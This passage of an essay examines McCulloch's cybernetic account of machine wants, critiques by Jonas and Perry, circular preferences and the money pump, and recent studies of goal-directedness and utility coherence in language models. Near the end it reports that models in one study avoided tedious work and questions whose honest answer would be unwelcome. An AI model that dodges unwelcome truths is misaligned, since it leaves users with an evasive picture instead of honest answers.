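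This argument exposes a weakness in McCulloch's account. He holds that only another feedback circuit can set a governor to any purpose, which leaves the question of what sets that other circuit. The 1950 essay follows this sequence only as far as the appetites. Two years later he offered something like an answer. Von Neumann had argued that a sufficiently complex machine could build others as complex as itself. As McCulloch describes it, the machine would combine a general-purpose computer, an assembler and a device for copying its instruction tape. It would pick up parts from its surroundings, build a machine like itself, give it a copy of the instructions and release it. If the copies varied, some would be better adapted than others. McCulloch suggests that human beings are themselves the product of such a series of robots, going back "to the primordial slime".

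On this view, the chain of settings needs no commander at the top. Lines of machines whose circuits failed to keep them supplied with parts would die out, and the goals of the surviving machines would belong to no designer. This answers the regress well, but it also gives Jonas most of what he wanted, because a machine that must find parts or disappear is close to having needs. The governor and the torpedo don't have to find parts to survive, so McCulloch would be defending possible machines and giving up his actual examples.

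Jonas's case also has weaknesses. People get many of their wants from their parents, so a goal's outside origin does not show that it belongs to someone else. Some wants also do not serve survival, such as the mathematician's wish for a proof or a hunger striker's wish to refuse food. Jonas could say that only a creature with needs can come to want such things, but the example of the pilot does not show this. In the end he relied on each person's experience of their own agency. He knew that reasoning from this to other organisms looked like "scientific high treason", but saw no other foundation for purpose in nature. That experience may be good evidence that people have purposes, but it is poor evidence about which things lack them.

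Perry had suggested a less demanding condition three decades earlier. In Nahas's account, Perry agreed that a thermostat's response compensates for a change in temperature, but saw no reason to say that the response happens *in order to* compensate for it. He thought one has to look at learning to speak of means and ends. When an animal tries one thing after another, some lasting tendency keeps it trying and determines what will count as success. Its acts are means because the animal keeps or drops them depending on whether they work.

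McCulloch does not make this distinction, but his theory allows for it. The governor fails Perry's condition because it makes the same kind of correction however badly things turn out, while the chess machine that wants to play meets it because it gives up moves that make its opponents quit. Perry's condition seems the most useful of those proposed for a theory of wanting, as it excludes the governor without requiring a machine to be alive.

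### Measuring goal-directedness in AI

In AI research, Kenton and colleagues (2022) offer a definition close to Perry's in *Discovering Agents*. They count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions affected the world differently. The weighted wheel does not qualify, and neither does an ordinary thermostat considered by itself. If someone connected the thermostat's switch to a cooler instead of a heater, it would keep chilling a room that was already too cold, whereas a machine that could learn from the falling temperature would stop.

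MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the matter into one of degree. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by treating every option as equally likely. Take a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on either side equally often. If the mouse goes to the cheese with probability p, the goal of getting cheese improves the prediction by

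p log₂(p/0.5) + (1−p) log₂((1−p)/0.5)

bits per choice. This comes to 1 bit for a mouse that always finds the cheese, about 0.28 bits for one that does so 80 per cent of the time, and nothing at 50 per cent.

The measure can score and compare only the goals that a researcher proposes. A mouse that always turns left scores zero bits for the goal of cheese and one bit for the goal of being on the left. Someone still has to decide which goals are worth considering, a difficulty Taylor would have recognised.

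Everitt and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* by giving the models their goals. They wanted to know how fully a model uses its abilities. They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on the parts of a task to estimate what each could do, then compared this estimate with how well it did on the whole task. The tasks required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. Most models did worse than their abilities allowed. Prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference, and a model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks.

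This separates trying from ability, which a plain test score does not. But the experimenter sets the goal, so even a perfect result would show only that a model serves a purpose well, which Jonas never denied machines could do. All of these methods also rely on behaviour, as the 1943 paper did. To test McCulloch's claim, researchers would have to look inside the network for something that registers the gap between the goal and the present state, and check that the activity stops when the gap closes.

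Philosophers disagree about what a system needs in order to have a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that, on a wide range of theories of mind, some systems built around language models already have beliefs and desires, and could have them without being conscious. On these theories, a desire is whatever plays the right part in producing action, so a stored goal that shapes a system's plans is a reasonable candidate. Nahas, by contrast, argues that an artefact's purpose always comes from an agent that made or uses it, where an agent is a system that pursues a way of life through many activities over its whole life cycle. On this view, failing at a task doesn't harm a language model, because it has no life of its own to damage.

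McCulloch would have sided with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, because he explained wanting by what a circuit does. Finding such a circuit in a language model would strengthen their case considerably, but it would do little to persuade Nahas or Jonas, who would still ask what the model stands to lose.

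## Whether a machine's wants must fit on one scale

In McCulloch's account, each appetite is a separate circuit with its own end. In his 1950 essay, he calls these ends "disparate and consequently incommensurable", meaning that no common unit measures them. Some acts are also incompatible, such as swallowing and breathing, so people are born with links by which one reflex inhibits the other. Between appetites, such dominance is rarely inborn or complete, and McCulloch says we call the outcome of their conflict "choice". He adds that dominance may be circular, with one appetite overriding a second, the second a third, and the third the first. If so, he argues, the common measure of all values is a "vain superstition" inherited from Plato, and trying to put food, water and sex on one scale is futile.

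### A net of six neurons

McCulloch had worked out the wiring for choice in *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945). An observer can see a choice only when one act occurs and an incompatible act does not. This requires two complete circuits and a branch by which one inhibits the other. If there are three incompatible acts, and A inhibits B and B inhibits C, the wiring still allows either A to inhibit C or C to inhibit A.

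| Acts on offer | A inhibits C (ranking) | C inhibits A (heterarchy) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| A and C | A | C |

Six neurons are enough to build the circular net, which McCulloch called a heterarchy. Arbib writes in *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values* that the word's dictionary meaning was rule by an alien, but that McCulloch's sense caught on in cybernetics.

McCulloch emphasized the shape of these nets. The net for a ranking can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossed wires, while the circular net needs a crossing or a doughnut-shaped surface. The argument against a common scale doesn't depend on this difference. A utility function gives each outcome one number, and the preferred of two outcomes always gets the higher number. For the circular net, the numbers would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself.

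The other net casts doubt on the inference marked by "consequently". It also has three separate circuits with three separate ends, yet the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe its choices perfectly. Separate circuits therefore do not rule out a common scale. The case against one depends largely on whether circles of preference, which do rule it out, really occur.

McCulloch considers only two acts at a time. If all three are available, the relays follow the 1943 rules, and A starts first, then nothing stops C, which shuts off A. B then shuts off C, and A shuts off B. This cycle repeats, so no want stays in control.

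### Rectangles and rats

McCulloch's own evidence is thin. While working on experimental aesthetics, he showed people three very similar rectangles in pairs. He later specified that the rectangles were divided into 2, 3 and 5 equal parts. People consistently preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. He threw the data away as inconsistent and gives no numbers. Because the rectangles were so similar, many of the choices may have been close to guesses, and a person who guesses on all three pairs will produce a circular preference one time in four.

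He also says that animal psychologists have found that "say, a hundred male rats", deprived of food and sex for a set period, will all prefer food to sex, sex to avoiding a shock, and avoiding a shock to food. He cites no experiment. The result would depend on the strength of the shock, since a rat might ignore a mild one to reach food but go without food to avoid a strong one. The preferences are circular only if both tests involving a shock used the same one.

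Group averages are no evidence that any individual has circular wants. Suppose three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, although each person is consistent. McCulloch knew this, since he describes three voters whose choice of leader depends in the same way on which two candidates stand. His remark in the essay that he saw the circle "on the average and by the single subject" is therefore the important detail of the rectangle experiment.

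Even a single subject's choices can add up to a circle when each one follows a ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days. When a student offers her two meeting places, she picks the one nearer to where she has just taught. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times, and C over A 20 times.

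If each choice comes from some consistent ranking, though not always the same one, the probabilities must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The professor just passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the limit. A colleague who picks A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time each, and A over C 70 per cent of the time, looks more sensible but fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

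### Later experiments

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued from observed cases of circular preference that utility theory often cannot describe people's preferences even approximately. He also had a theory that predicts such circles when people judge by several criteria. For example, someone who always takes the option that wins on two criteria out of three can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without changing their mind.

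In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) wrote that neither May's experiment nor several others had found a statistically significant violation of transitivity, and he set out to produce one. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each time the prize dropped, the chance of winning rose by only 1/24, which the students saw as a slightly larger slice of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore this small difference between neighboring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but to choose the better chance of winning when the gambles were far apart.

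Tversky screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who showed this tendency, and gave them every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight had circular preferences, five of them to a statistically significant degree. One student took the bigger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the smallest prize over the largest 85 per cent of the time. Another described almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. When he explained transitivity to the students (the condition that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), they were almost certain their own choices met it.

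Regenwetter and colleagues report that a later reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne found only one of these violations significant under the correct test. For the first student's choices among the gambles with the largest, middle and smallest prizes, the sum is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. This is over the limit, but with 20 choices per pair the excess could easily be chance.

Regenwetter and colleagues also applied their test to 107 sets of group data. Twelve fell outside the limits, four of them significantly, which is about what chance would produce. This result removes much of the supposed evidence for circular preferences, but it does not show that the individuals were consistent. If half a group had circular preferences in one direction and half in the other, every pair would split evenly and the group would pass.

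Circles can also come from a sensible rule. For example, three lotteries might each have three equally likely prizes: 2, 4 or 9 in the first; 1, 6 or 8 in the second; and 3, 5 or 7 in the third. All have an average prize of 5. The first pays more than the second in five cases out of nine, and the same is true of the second against the third and the third against the first. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will go in a circle. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries on this principle and found that circles could be the most common pattern, even after considering explanations based on random but transitive choice.

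Circular preferences seem fairly rare in animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, far more than McCulloch's six, but it chooses between foods as if it maximised utility, according to Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*. The worms chose only between foods, though, whereas McCulloch's rats had to choose between different wants. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* says that mixing motivations in one test could cause circular preferences, so the rat experiment would still be worth doing properly.

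### The money pump

Defenders of utility theory can grant that hunger and curiosity have nothing in common. A utility function records only which outcomes someone would choose over others, so values need not be amounts of one substance. For a finite set of options, such a function exists whenever the preferences are transitive and complete. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. McCulloch's attack on Plato's common measure therefore does not apply to much of modern utility theory, except where preferences are circular.

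The money pump is the usual argument that a rational agent must avoid circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay 1 unit of money to swap for the one it prefers. It starts with A and 10 units.

| Swap | Holds afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 10 |
| A for C | C | 9 |
| C for B | B | 8 |
| B for A | A | 7 |

The agent ends up with what it started with but is 3 units poorer, and the trader can begin again. McCulloch saw no reason to expect ranked preferences to have more survival value than circular ones. The money pump suggests a reason, since an animal that kept circling from one source of food to another would waste energy much as the agent wastes money.

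The amount of money an agent can lose through circular preferences varies. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who pays 11 for one basket of goods when a second basket would have cost 8. On another trip she pays 9 for the second basket when the first would have cost 7. A trader who bought each basket at its lower price and sold it to her at the higher one would make 5, or 25 per cent of the 20 she spent.

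An agent with circular preferences can stop the pump. If it foresees the whole series of swaps, it can refuse the first one. It can also follow a rule never to take anything worse than an option it has already given up. After swapping A for C, it would then refuse B, because it prefers A to B and has given up A, so it loses only 1. Under this rule, though, the agent doesn't always act on its preference between the two things in front of it.

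The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses of this kind. His argument relies on incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. No utility function fits these preferences, because B would need the same number as both A and A−, whose numbers must differ. A careless agent might swap A for B and then B for A−, and end up worse off. The rule about options already given up prevents this too, and here it never requires the agent to act against a preference.

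The absence of a settled preference supports McCulloch's word "incommensurable" better than his circular preferences do. If two ends have no common measure, an agent would presumably often have no settled preference between them, and McCulloch's remark that dominance between appetites is rarely complete leaves room for that. Such an agent can lack a single scale without being open to exploitation.

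### Choices made by language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the choices of 23 language models, all from 2024 or earlier, fit one utility function. They wrote 500 outcomes of very different kinds, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. A model saw two outcomes at a time and had to answer "A" or "B". They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some randomness, and looked for the values that best fitted the formula

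P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the gap in utility into a probability. If the average utilities differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples were circular, compared with 25 per cent for random answers. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also changed little when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, added typing errors, rephrased them or relabelled the options. This counts against McCulloch, who would have expected a common scale to fail for ends as different as a kayak and the relief of poverty.

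The order of the options did matter. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. It always chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models express indifference by always answering "A", and they averaged over both orders, which improved the fit. The car example supports their conclusion, but always answering "A" need not always mean indifference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found transitivity scores of at least 0.957 out of 1 in choices between investment portfolios, yet Gemma 4 scored zero on whether it treated identical portfolios alike. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), changing the framing shifted some models' choices between short-term and long-term rewards by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others.

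In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy. They took outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After checks, 100 of these sets remained. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers an outcome to some statement, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to that statement. Otherwise, its preferences go in a circle.

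Across 16 model configurations, the win rate rose or stayed level at every step in only 59.5 per cent of cases on average. The figure ranged from 10.1 per cent, for a model that had not been trained as an assistant, to 80.1 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. Reasoning raised the figure for the smallest GPT-5.4 model from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. When the models directly compared two versions on the same ladder, they ordered them correctly 97.3 per cent of the time.

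Not all of the other 40 per cent are circular preferences, since even a fall in the win rate from 50 to 48 per cent counts as a failure. A smooth upward trend fitted most of the data well. The models did worst on religion and personal freedom, which Ajayi and colleagues link to real disagreement in the texts the models learned from. The results are compatible with a rough common scale, but not with the precise one that a utility function implies.

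Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) come closest to McCulloch's question in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, though they cite May and Tversky but not him. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from sets of 50 items, in four wordings and both orders. In one task, the models had to choose which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car. gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Irregularities of this general kind remained significant in every model and task when the wording and order stayed fixed.

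Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with random noise can explain the results. Their test assumes the same noise for every item, but the formula in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance, so it allows some patterns that the test rejects. The formula does not allow a circle like the one above, in which a majority of choices favours each option over the next.

They also fitted a mixture of up to five consistent rankings, much as Regenwetter and colleagues had done for people. In most cases the mixture predicted unseen choices at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes. For some models, a single ranking was enough on some tasks, as it was for Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas. If this is right, a model that needs several rankings has no single scale, but not for McCulloch's reason. It is more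 like the professor, who switches between rankings, than a net wired in a circle.

Irregular choices also appeared when the question was which of two cities has more people. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers placed Denver third of 50 cities, while the main one placed it 41st. Populations do share a common scale, so circular answers can come from confusion about the facts. Circular moral choices therefore do not by themselves show that a model has incommensurable ends.

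All these tests ask for a judgement, whereas a want in McCulloch's sense drives activity until it reaches its goal. A model that chooses the kayak by answering "A" does nothing to get it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, came closer to testing wants by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. But a stable dislike of tedium is compatible with preferences that form either a ranking or a circle. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

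Training may also push models towards a single scale, because developers commonly use a reward model that scores each answer with one number. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that three people with different rankings can produce a circular group preference, which no such model can represent. A good fit to one utility function may therefore partly reflect how the model was trained. Other methods do not require transitive preferences and can learn from circular ones, so engineers do not have to build a machine around one scale. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), nobody had yet run the standard economic tests of consistency on models trained in this way.
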